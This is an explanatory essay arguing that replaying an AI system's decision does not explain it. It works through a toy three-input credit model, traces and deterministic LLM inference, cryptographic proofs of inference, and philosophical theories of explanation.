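# Why reproducing an AI decision does not by itself explain it

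## Reproducing, tracing, explaining and understanding a decision

An AI system's decision is reproducible if running the system again with the same inputs, weights, code and settings gives the same output. An explanation of the decision answers a question about why the system gave that output. People easily confuse the two because both involve reviewing a past decision and both require good records.

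The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), broadly defines an AI system as a machine-based system that, for a given set of objectives, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers both a large language model and a lender's scoring formula with three inputs. The formula is the better place to start because it shows that reproducing a decision differs from explaining it even when every number is visible.

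### A credit model small enough to write out

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three facts. Monthly income in thousands of euros is x1. Arrears, meaning overdue payments on earlier debts, is x2: 1 if the applicant has any, 0 if not. The last, x3, is 1 if the applicant lives in a postcode that the lender has flagged as risky, and 0 otherwise. From these the model computes three internal values:

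- h1 = max(0, x1 − 1)
- h2 = max(0, x2 + x3)
- h3 = max(0, x2 + x3 − 1)

The expression max(0, …) keeps a positive number and replaces any other number with 0. The score is h1 − 2·h2 + 2·h3, and the model approves the loan if the score is above 0.

This is a tiny neural network. The fixed numbers in the formulas, such as the −2 in front of h2 or the 1 subtracted from the income, are its parameters, which people loosely call weights. They are the same for every applicant. A person chose these by hand, but real networks often have billions of parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. The internal values are the numbers the model computes between input and output in a single run, and they can change with each applicant.

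An applicant who earns 2,000 euros a month, has arrears and lives in a flagged postcode has the input (2, 1, 1). The internal values are 1, 2 and 1. The score is 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, and the model refuses the loan.

The lender stores the inputs, the formulas with their weights, the software version and settings, the internal values, the score and the refusal. A stored record of one run is called a *trace*, and this one is complete because it includes every step of the calculation. To *replay* the decision means to run the system again from the trace and compare the outputs. Anyone can replay this decision by hand and will get −1 every time.

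The applicant asks whether the postcode counted. The trace shows x3 in the formula for h2, which lowers the score, and in the formula for h3, which raises it, so the postcode may have hurt or helped. The internal values 1, 2, 1 cannot settle the question, because they could be the same whether the postcode was irrelevant or decisive. Two altered versions of the model give this applicant the same internal values and the same score, −1, as the original. One, with h2 = max(0, 2·x2) and h3 = max(0, x2), ignores the postcode. The other, with h2 = max(0, 2·x3) and h3 = max(0, x3), ignores arrears and uses only income and postcode.

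The trace also contains the original formulas, and a patient reader could use them to work out what would have happened with a different postcode. But that is a new calculation about an applicant who is not in the record, and replaying the decision does not include it.

### What a record covers

Few real decisions come from a model alone. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists what a deployed system's behaviour depends on: the source code, the model version, the instructions, the settings for looking up outside information, the definitions of the tools it can use, the runtime configuration and the environment. Any of these can change while the source code stays the same. If the credit model sits inside an assistant that fetches each applicant's arrears from a database, its decisions can differ between Monday and Tuesday even though the weights are identical. Azarang accepts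 that a fingerprint of the source code is enough to identify the system if the developer has pinned the model, keeps the instructions with the code, uses fixed tools and allows no lookups at run time.

Many deployed systems are harder to identify exactly from their records. In a survey of the documentation of 47 software-delivery platforms, Azarang found none whose default record identifies the whole combination of components by a fingerprint computed from its contents. Sixteen of the 27 platforms that serve models and agents record version numbers by default, but those numbers are reached through pointers that someone can redirect. This weakens a replay, because its value depends on assurance that it runs the same system.

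*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) takes a still wider view, treating automated decision-making as a process involving both people and technology that begins when someone conceives the system and continues through its use, its consequences and any later investigation. People at the lender decided to collect postcodes, drew up the list of flagged ones and set the bar at 0. The trace of applicant (2, 1, 1) contains the results of those choices but not how anyone made them.

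*Traceability* has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, a decision is traceable if somebody has a trace of it. Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) gives the wide sense, which requires establishing how a system worked, how its makers created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Software standards also tend toward the wide sense. One that Azarang quotes defines traceability through the relationships that people can establish between things such as requirements, system elements and tests, and another is concerned with how far each element of a product establishes its reason for existing.

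Kroll's definition of tracing includes explaining, so a system that nobody can explain cannot be fully traceable. Two people can therefore disagree about whether traceability provides an explanation merely because one means a log file and the other means the whole history and purpose of the system. The open question is whether a log file provides an explanation.

Reproducibility has a more settled meaning, taken from computational science. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) recommends that researchers report their input data, their methods with each computational step and parameter, and their computing environment, including the operating system, hardware and software libraries. A second researcher has reproduced the work if the two results are consistent, which in most cases means identical bit for bit.

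The committee also cautions that if the source code contains a mistake, a second researcher who runs the same code will reproduce the mistake. Likewise, if a clerk had entered somebody else's arrears, the lender's replay would still return −1. Sharing data and code gives other people the chance to look for such errors. The National Academies cite an economist who, while trying to reproduce earlier results, uncovered faults in a statistics program that many researchers in the field were using. The discovery came from examining the software, since a matching output alone would not have revealed the faults.

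### Three forms of transparency

Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computation, which help describe what the lender has and what it still lacks. Functional transparency is knowing the algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. Run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data used.

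A trace of the credit decision provides run transparency, and the formulas provide much of the structural transparency. Functional transparency would be a rule for which applicants the model refuses, simple enough for a loan officer to state in a sentence. Few people could work out that rule from the formulas at a glance.

Creel argues, using several examples, that having one form of transparency does not guarantee having another. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt the data. A scientist could know the algorithm and the code perfectly and still miss this, because the fault occurs while the program is running. In cosmology, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey implemented the same model in two standard software packages, compared the results and found coding errors that their field had not known about. They had known what the calculation was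 supposed to be, but not how the code performed it. Conversely, someone can go through a climate model's code function by function without being able to state the algorithm that the whole program now follows, because programmers have patched it over the years with fixes that have no theoretical motivation.

The case most similar to the refused applicant's is a neural network that classifies images. Creel observes that a person given the weights and an image could trace the response of each of the network's thousands of neurons and so predict the classification. Without further analysis, that person still wouldn't know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed.

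A natural reply, which Creel finds in the work of Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of computer simulation, is that a computation becomes transparent if it is slowed down until a human can examine each step. Creel answers that for a long program this could take more than a human lifetime, so the transparency exists only in principle, and that someone who did examine every step might still not know how the steps work together to produce the result. Tracing the computation from one input to one output also shows only one path through the program. Creel asks whether a model would count as transparent if the only path anyone could follow were the one that immediately produces an error message. A replay also follows only one path, however carefully someone records it.

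These cases show that achieving one form of transparency does not guarantee another, though Creel allows that an effort to improve one will sometimes improve another. Deriving the credit model's rule from its formulas takes a few minutes of algebra, but doing the same for a network with billions of weights is a research programme.

### What happened, how, and why

Standards bodies have tried to mark the same differences with separate terms. In its 2023 framework, NIST uses transparency for "what happened" in the system, explainability for "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability for "why" it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. A replay shows "what happened" by confirming that these inputs, in this system, lead to a score of −1.

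The questions are more useful than the labels, whose meanings have varied. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) tied transparency to whether an output is sufficient for evaluating compliance, explainability to whether people can easily understand how the model operates, and interpretability to whether they can use the output to make a meaningful decision. In *Philosophy of science at sea*, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report that neither computer scientists nor philosophers agree on a systematic distinction between explainability and interpretability, and they discuss the two together. The line between "how" and "why" is not firm either, because someone who asks why often wants an account of how a mechanism works.

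NIST is revising the framework. According to the agency, the White House told it in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. These changes do not affect the three questions, and NIST still offers the 2023 version for download during the revision.

An explanation is an answer that somebody can write down, and understanding is a person's grasp of that answer. Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the modern debate about explanation, regarded understanding as a psychological by-product, but Beisbart and Räz note that many philosophers of science have abandoned that view. Some of them, including Henk de Regt, hold that understanding why something happens takes abilities, such as anticipating what follows from a theory without working through the full derivation. By that standard, a loan officer who understands the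 credit model can say roughly, without calculating, how an applicant with arrears and an income of 3,500 euros will fare. Someone who has only the trace of another applicant's decision cannot make that prediction.

Scientists may know every parameter of a large neural network and still not understand its dynamics, Beisbart and Räz write, because they cannot easily match the activity of so many interacting neurons to features that people recognise in the data. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, warns that technical explanations tend to describe a tool's mechanism at the expense of its context, and that some are just-so stories that make a wrong account more believable.

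### The claim, and the people who need more than a replay

The thesis is that reproducing a system's output does not guarantee that anyone can explain why the system gave it. Replay may still be very useful, and may even be a practical precondition for most serious attempts to explain a decision. The thesis also leaves open the harder question of whether a complete record might already be an explanation for a reader with enough time and skill.

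Whether an explanation is sufficient depends on who is asking. Kroll argues that the value of an explanation depends on what needs explaining, to whom, and what conclusions that person should draw from it. Four audiences have a stake in the refusal of applicant (2, 1, 1), and they want to do different things.

The applicant wants to know whether the refusal was justified, whether to contest it and perhaps what to change before applying again. Beisbart and Räz suggest that a right to explanation is arguably a right to this sort of justification more than to a scientific account of the model. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO), includes a "rationale explanation", which gives the reasons for a decision in accessible, non-technical terms. It also includes a "responsibility explanation", which tells people whom to contact for a human review.

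A regulator wants to judge the lender, so a single refusal is seldom its main concern. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of "Super Intelligence", its current term for AI, in credit decisions and other business. It directs them to look at what the bank permits the system to do, what happens if an output is unfit for its purpose, who is accountable, and what evidence shows that the controls work. Kroll would go further and have policy require the assumptions, choices and tests of adequacy behind a system *instead of* an explanation of each thing it does. One example is a credit model that learns to rely on the quality of a borrower's clothes. Clothes may well correlate with income, but they don't make anyone creditworthy, so proper validation should reject the model. A flagged postcode raises the same suspicion, and reproducing the lender's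 decisions, however many, would not address it.

An overseer, who is responsible for watching a running system and stopping or correcting it, has less time. The overseer most urgently needs to know whether the refusal is a one-off error or the first of several, and which intervention would fix it without breaking something else. NIST notes that explainable systems are easier to debug and monitor.

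Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work on the inside. They want an account general enough to predict what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. They treat this applicant's trace as a single data point and want to know what h2 and h3 are doing together.

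## Recording and replaying a decision, and what a match proves

A person can replay the credit model by hand. Replaying a large language model takes a much longer trace, and the model may produce different text on replay even when the trace looks complete.

### What to store

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model's network then scores each possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the scoring and picking until it picks a token that ends the reply or reaches a length limit.

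Each of these steps depends on something that can change, so the trace needs the exact weights and their numerical precision, the tokenizer, the full prompt, the software versions and the type of hardware. The full prompt may contain a developer's instructions and search results as well as the user's words. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, points out that the same calculation may give a different value on another graphics processor (GPU) or under another version of the mathematical library.

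The sampling settings matter because most systems pick tokens partly at random. At a temperature of 0 the system always picks the highest-scoring token, and at higher temperatures it picks lower-scoring ones more often. The random numbers usually come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed gives the same sequence. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, note that a developer can always redesign software so that all its random choices follow from one recorded seed, so even a lottery can be replayed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes how SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, computes noise from the seed, adds it to the tokens' scores and picks the token with the highest total. The same inputs and seed therefore always give the same token. The seed used in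 training can also affect decisions, but a replay uses the finished weights.

An AI agent, which pursues a task by calling tools such as searches and databases, needs a longer record. Suppose the lender's assistant is handling an applicant who earns 2,500 euros and lives outside the flagged postcodes. At ten o'clock it looks up the applicant's arrears, the database returns 1, and the model refuses the loan with a score of −0.5. At eleven the credit bureau corrects the entry to 0. A replay at noon that queries the database again will produce a score of 1.5 and approve the loan. The trace must therefore store the value the database returned at ten, and the replay must use it. Kroll and colleagues state the general requirement that a fully reproducible system capture every interaction with its environment as an explicit input.

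The stored answer still doesn't show how the wrong entry got into the bureau's database. In *Decision Provenance* (2019), Singh, Cobbe and Norval observe that people usually lose track of data once it moves between organisations' systems. They propose recording the whole chain of inputs and knock-on effects across connected systems, so that an investigator can find the source of an error and who is responsible. The law may require parts of such a record, but a log that meets the legal requirements can still lack the detail needed to replay the decision.

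### Same text, same decision, same odds

Suppose the assistant writes its own refusal letters, and a replay begins with "We regret" where the original began with "Unfortunately". The decision is the same, and the applicant probably doesn't care about the different wording. An investigator might, because it shows that something in the run changed.

Replaying a decision with its recorded seed does not show how likely that decision was. Suppose that, at a temperature above 0, the assistant would refuse an applicant in 60 runs out of 100 and approve them in the other 40. If the recorded seed produces a refusal, every replay will too, and the decision will look as firm as the credit model's −1. Only runs with fresh seeds would show that the applicant could easily have been approved.

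*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that inference (running a trained model) should not be made deterministic at all, because the distribution of a model's outputs matters, not any single output. This is a good reason not to judge a system by one replay, but a weaker reason not to make runs repeatable, since anyone who wants variation can change the seed.

### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 there is no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same reply. In practice, the online services that companies offer often give different replies, ultimately because computers round numbers.

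Floating-point numbers, the usual format for these calculations, keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a simplified machine keeps three, and one token's score is the sum of 10.0 and four contributions of 0.04. If the machine starts from 10.0 and adds the small numbers one at a time, it gets 10.04 at each step and rounds it back to 10.0, so the score ends at 10.0. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.16, and then 10.16, which it rounds to 10.2. A rival token with a score of 10.1 would win with the first order of addition and lose with the second, although the model and the prompt are the same.

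Real machines work in binary, but the effect is the same. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of 0.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a common explanation for why the order of addition changes from one run to the next, that a GPU's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply to language models. When it multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same every time, to the last bit. The programs that carry out such operations on a GPU, called kernels, can add numbers in the order they arrive, but the ones that generate text typically don't.

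A server processes prompts from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch rises and falls with the load. When the batch is large, a kernel can compute each sum on a single core. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split a sum into pieces and combine the partial results at the end. This changes the order of addition, which can change the score. The server would produce the same results if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls who else is sending prompts, and a trace of one user's run doesn't record the other users' requests.

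Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

### The repair and its cost

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large mixture-of-experts model, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. But each new token depends on the text before it, so even a harmless difference can change the rest of a reply.

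The company then switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 completions were identical. It measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by generating 1,000 short replies on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds, the first deterministic version took 55, and a version with a better kernel for one operation took 42.

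Engineers have since made deterministic inference faster. In LMSYS's tests with the two faster of three sets of kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode was on average 34.35% slower than its normal mode. In sets of 50 trials using prompts that shared a long opening, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. Still, LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility, and at first the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models.

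An average slowdown also doesn't show which users are slowed down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one user asks for determinism, the whole batch has to run on the slower kernels, which cut the server's output by 56% in its test. It proposes generating text speculatively and then verifying it. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels. Most of these give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape, so a server can get repeatable results by padding its batches to a fixed shape. *Vosti* (2026) warns that repairing the kernels is not enough. The scheduler, which decides what the server processes and when, and the cache of earlier results must also give the kernels the same inputs.

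All these repairs assume that the replay runs on the same hardware and software as the original. *DiFR* points out that real deployments often mix different GPUs and different programs for running the model, so a checker may have to accept an approximate match. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of the network's internal values that takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens and tolerates changes in hardware and in the order of addition. In its tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. A match is therefore good evidence that a provider ran the right model on the right prompt. It does not show that every token is the one an exact replay would give, because when two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen.

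### Proving a run without revealing it

Replaying a decision requires access to the trace, and the organisation that holds the trace may have reasons not to share it. A lender may regard its formulas as a trade secret, and a tax authority that publishes its rules for choosing audits helps people evade audits. Kroll and colleagues describe how such an organisation could still prove that it decided under rules it had announced and applied them consistently. They call this *procedural regularity*.

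A cryptographic commitment is a digital equivalent of a document in a sealed envelope. A lender computes a short string from its formulas and publishes it. Nobody can work back from the string to the formulas. If a court later orders disclosure, the lender hands over the formulas with a key, and anyone can check that they match the published string. Finding different formulas that also match is computationally infeasible, so the lender cannot swap them. If the lender published the string before any applications arrived, it cannot have tailored the rules to a particular applicant.

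A zero-knowledge proof lets an applicant check a lender's decision without seeing the formulas behind it. The lender commits separately to its rules, the applicant's data and the decision. It then publishes a mathematical proof that applying those rules to those data gives that decision, and the proof reveals nothing else about them. The applicant can also check whether the lender used the same committed rules for everybody.

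When a decision involves random choices, a matching replay doesn't show that the seed was chosen fairly. An official could try a thousand seeds and record the one that selects a friend. The trace would still be complete, and every replay would match. Kroll and colleagues therefore suggest deriving the seed from several values, for example one each from the applicant, the decision-maker and a trusted third party, so that nobody controls the result alone.

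The main obstacle to proving a neural network's computation has been the time it takes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388.3 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method commits to the whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds and opens only a sampled path through the network, which the checker inspects in about 12 milliseconds. This is much faster, but it leaves most of the computation unchecked.

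Two systems from November 2026 work with much larger models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. Without such a proof, users cannot tell whether a routing service has substituted a cheaper model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. The second system, Sable, proved a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU, according to Solberg's *Sable* (2026). Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and a proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents.

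Solberg's comparison of FlashProve and Sable shows how much depends on what a proof covers. FlashProve handles a version of Llama 4 Maverick with about 400 billion parameters and keeps the weights secret. But by default a proof checks only one token. FlashProve doesn't cover random sampling, and a truncated reply passes as a shorter one. A Sable proof covers every token, the stopping rule and any random draws, which start from a seed the server did not choose. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and an observer could reconstruct the weights after roughly 19,000 proofs, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

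Sable also avoids the rounding problem, but its method changes the model. Solberg replaces the floating-point calculations with whole-number arithmetic in which the inputs determine every rounding step. The converted version of Qwen2.5-32B gives the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard test text. The proof applies to the converted model, so a provider that wants to use the proof has to serve that version to customers.

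### What a match establishes

How much a match proves depends on who kept the record. If the lender writes and replays the record itself, a match shows only that the record is internally consistent. An employee who changes the arrears entry and the score together will still produce a match. If somebody else holds a copy, or the lender committed to the record's contents when the decision was made, a match shows that this version of the system gives this output for these inputs and that nobody has altered them since.

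Being able to replay a decision also helps people challenge errors. An applicant who has never missed a payment but finds x2 = 1 in the trace knows which entry to dispute, and can recalculate the score with the correct value.

A court has accepted that the law may require, for its own sake, that people have the chance to make such a check. From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated its teachers partly by a score that a private company, SAS, calculated from their students' progress in standardised tests. The district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of low scores, and it aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and would not show it even to the district, which never checked the scores. The teachers' union sued. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern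 District of Texas decided which of the claims could proceed.

The district conceded that teachers could not replicate their own scores with the information they had. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code. The scores also depended on one another, much as a language model's reply can depend on the other requests processed in the same batch. Correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A teacher therefore needed the data behind all the scores to verify one.

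The judge relied on an earlier case about air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested, and an appeals court held that this denied them due process. In the Houston case, the judge found that teachers, too, had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct and might lose their jobs by mistake. The district objected that the Constitution does not require replication to the last decimal point, but an error of one hundredth of a point could move a teacher into a different category. The judge let the claim go ahead and added that the proper remedy would be to drop the policy and keep the company's secrets protected.

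The judge used "accurate score" to mean only one that the company had calculated correctly, from the right data and by its own method. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching, because the Constitution lets a government use an imprecise measure as long as it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The case ended in a settlement. According to the American Federation of Teachers, the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standards, which in practice ended the use of these scores to dismiss teachers.

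### What a match leaves open

Even if SAS had opened its software and every teacher had obtained a matching score, the dispute over whether the score measured good teaching would have remained. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy, and that a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification is lawful or socially acceptable. Kim (2017) replies to them in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes outside the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes.

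As the credit model showed, a match also does not reveal which inputs mattered or what the system would do in other cases. Kroll and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs that go further, such as one showing that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Such a proof covers a run that never took place, and someone first has to choose which alternative to check.

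## Choosing what would count as an explanation

A field guide to birds can describe a species entirely correctly without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* uses this example to introduce an assumption behind most theories of explanation, that claims can be true, accurate and well supported without explaining anything of interest. The theories differ on what a mere description lacks.

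A replay of the credit decision is accurate too, so whether it explains the refusal depends on the standard for explanation. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) apply four traditional accounts of explanation to a neural network that classifies mammograms, and they recommend using whichever account best suits the purpose. But a replay satisfies some of these accounts far more easily than others.

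### Deduction from laws

The modern debate began when Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, proposed that an explanation is a kind of argument. Its conclusion describes the event to be explained, and its premises include at least one general law and usually some particular facts. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, and it must not follow if the law is removed. The premises must also be true and testable by experiment or observation.

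One of Hempel and Oppenheim's examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury briefly drops before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and leaves more room for the mercury. Then the mercury warms up too, and it climbs because it expands more than glass does. The facts about this thermometer, together with the laws of how heat spreads and how materials expand, imply the drop and the rise. Anyone who knew all this beforehand could have predicted both, and Hempel and Oppenheim thought an explanation is not fully adequate unless it could have served as a prediction.

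A replay does well by this standard. Anyone with the formulas and the input (2, 1, 1) can deduce a score of −1 and a refusal, and could have done so before the lender ran the model. Erasmus and colleagues build the same kind of argument for the mammogram network. They treat its weights as law-like premises, add the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class, and use the numbers that encode the image as particular facts.

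It is doubtful, however, that weights are laws. Hempel and Oppenheim point out that "every apple in basket b at time t is red" may be true and has the general form of a law, but nobody would use it to explain why one of the apples is red. The statement covers only a limited set of things and names a particular object, the basket. "This lender's model gives every applicant with the input (2, 1, 1) a score of −1" also names a particular object. Hempel and Oppenheim do accept some such statements as *derivative* laws, which follow from wider ones. But the lender's rule of subtracting 2 for each unit of h2 does not follow from the laws of physics alone, because the computer's behaviour follows from them only given that somebody loaded these weights onto it.

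Someone could instead count the weights among the particular facts, but then the refusal follows from those facts by arithmetic alone, and the argument no longer needs a law. Hempel and Oppenheim rule out such arguments. The law of gravitation, combined with the fact that Mary is blonde and blue-eyed, implies that Mary is blonde, but it doesn't explain why she is blonde, because the conclusion was already among the facts. A full trace has the same fault more plainly, since it contains the refusal. An explanatory argument built from a trace must at least leave out the stored output.

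Rejecting the replay on this ground alone would be too strict, because the same standard would rule out much of biology and economics. Biologists use Mendel's law of segregation in their explanations, for example, even though the law, which gives each of two versions of a gene an even chance of ending up in a sperm or egg cell, has exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers call such generalisations laws, while others conclude that explanations don't need laws. The lender's formulas also differ importantly from the apples. Putting a green apple in the basket would not turn it red, but putting a new applicant with the same three facts through the model would produce a score of −1.

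Two famous counterexamples are more serious because they apply even if weights are laws. In one, anyone can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of light. They can also deduce the height from the shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. The same reversal is possible with the credit model. Given a score of −1, arrears and a flagged postcode, the formulas imply that the applicant earns 2,000 euros. The deduction is valid, but the score doesn't explain why the applicant earns that amount.

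The other counterexample comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All males who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a male who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills are not the reason he fails to get pregnant. Similarly, the altered credit model that ignores postcodes refuses everyone who has arrears, lives in a flagged postcode and earns 2,000 euros, and the applicant's refusal follows from that. An applicant who accepted this as the explanation would wrongly blame the postcode.

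Erasmus and colleagues reply that an irrelevant premise may make a deductive explanation much worse, but it is still an explanation. They add that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in this way. This reply may successfully defend the definition, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know whether the postcode mattered.

Hempel later allowed explanations in which the premises only make the event highly probable. Suppose the lender's assistant picks its tokens partly at random and refuses a certain applicant in 90 runs out of 100. Hempel could then explain a refusal, but not an approval in one of the other 10 runs. Salmon thought that people understand the likely and the unlikely result of a truly random process equally well, because no further fact determines which one occurs. The assistant's result, however, is determined by the seed. Adding the seed to the premises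 makes either result follow with certainty, but the seed has no bearing on the applicant's credit.

### Causal processes

The arguments in both counterexamples seem to fail as explanations because they don't cite causes. The flagpole causes the shadow and not the other way round, and the pills don't cause Jones's failure to get pregnant. In 1984 Salmon proposed that explaining an event means tracing the causal processes and interactions that led up to it.

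Wesley Salmon's test for a causal process is whether it can carry a mark. A scuff on a baseball travels with the ball. If someone changes a shadow's shape at one point, the change disappears as the shadow moves on unless they keep intervening, so the shadow fails the test. In a causal interaction, two processes meet and alter each other, as when two cars collide and both are left dented.

A running model passes the test. If an engineer changes h1 from 1 to 5 in the middle of the credit calculation, the change carries through to the score, which becomes 3 instead of −1. If the engineer changes h1 only in the stored log, nothing else changes, so in this respect the log is like a shadow of the run. Replaying the decision starts a new causal process that goes through the same steps. For the mammogram network, Erasmus and colleagues count each layer's operations as causal processes and the signals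 between nodes as interactions. Salmon's account also rules out the backwards deduction as an explanation, because the computer calculates the score from the income.

Salmon's test does not deal with irrelevance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a billiards example from Christopher Hitchcock, who objects that a cue gives the ball momentum but also leaves a spot of chalk on it, and the ball carries both across the table. Both pass the test, though only the momentum helps explain where the next ball goes. John Jones's pills also pass, since they dissolve and enter his bloodstream. A computer likewise stores the postcode, fetches it and adds it to other numbers by the same physical means it uses for the arrears. Following these steps shows that the postcode took part in the calculation, but not whether it made any difference to the refusal.

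Salmon conceded the point in 1997 and suggested combining causal processes with statistics on whether a factor changes the probability of the outcome. The lender would then have to compare many applicants, which it cannot do with a single trace. Even good statistics can fit more than one causal structure. If A causes B and B causes C, the correlations can be the same as if B causes both A and C.

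Tracing processes raises a different difficulty in large systems. Suppose a gas expands into a bigger container and settles at a lower pressure. Nobody could follow each of its 6 × 10²³ molecules, and even a complete account of their paths wouldn't show that many other paths would have led to the same pressure. Physicists explain the pressure with quantities such as volume and temperature, which summarise what the molecules do together. Similarly, a full trace of a large language model's run contains an enormous number of multiplications but doesn't show which could have gone differently without changing the answer.

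### What would have changed the outcome

James Woodward's 2003 account defines explanation partly in terms of these unrealised alternatives. On his view, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is a manipulation of C that can affect E only through C, as in a well-run randomised experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), an explanation on this account needs a true generalisation linking C to E, the actual value of C, and information about how E would change if C had other values.

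One of its examples is the electric field around a long, straight, evenly charged wire. The field's strength is λ/(2πε₀r), where λ is the charge per unit of length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Physicists derive this formula from a law that also lets them calculate the field if the wire is bent into a loop. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because repainting the wire would not change the field. Likewise, birth control pills do not explain why John Jones is not pregnant, because he would not get pregnant if he stopped taking them.

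A replay holds every input and weight fixed, so it involves no intervention and fails this standard.

It is less clear whether the trace as a whole counts as an explanation. It contains the formulas, which serve as the generalisation, and the inputs, which serve as the actual values. Anyone can change the income from 2,000 to 3,500 euros, keep the other inputs fixed and get a score of 0.5, which means approval. On a generous reading of Woodward's conditions, the formulas already meet them and replaying the decision adds nothing. A stricter reading requires somebody to work out the results of such changes first. Erasmus and colleagues take a generous view, holding that a complete description explains a network's output however hard it is to understand.

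Woodward also asks over what range of interventions a generalisation holds. For example, the force of a spring grows in proportion to how far someone stretches it, until it breaks. In the credit model, each extra 1,000 euros of income above the first 1,000 adds a point to the score, but a rise in income below that level changes nothing. The trace of a single applicant who earns 2,000 euros does not show this limit unless somebody examines the formula for h1.

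Defining causes through interventions will not satisfy philosophers who want a definition free of causal terms, because the definition of an intervention already relies on the idea of one thing affecting another. This hardly matters for software, where an engineer can set a number and rerun the program. The practical difficulty is deciding which number to change, what value to give it, and what to hold fixed.

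### Parts and what they do

A randomised trial can show that a drug leads to recovery without showing how the drug works. The trial meets Woodward's standard for a causal claim, but many scientists would still want to know the drug's mechanism. In 2000 Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities, organised so that they regularly lead from starting conditions to an end result. A cell starts making a protein, for example, when messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, and finishes when the ribosome releases the protein. A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts involved between those two points, what each part does and how they are organised.

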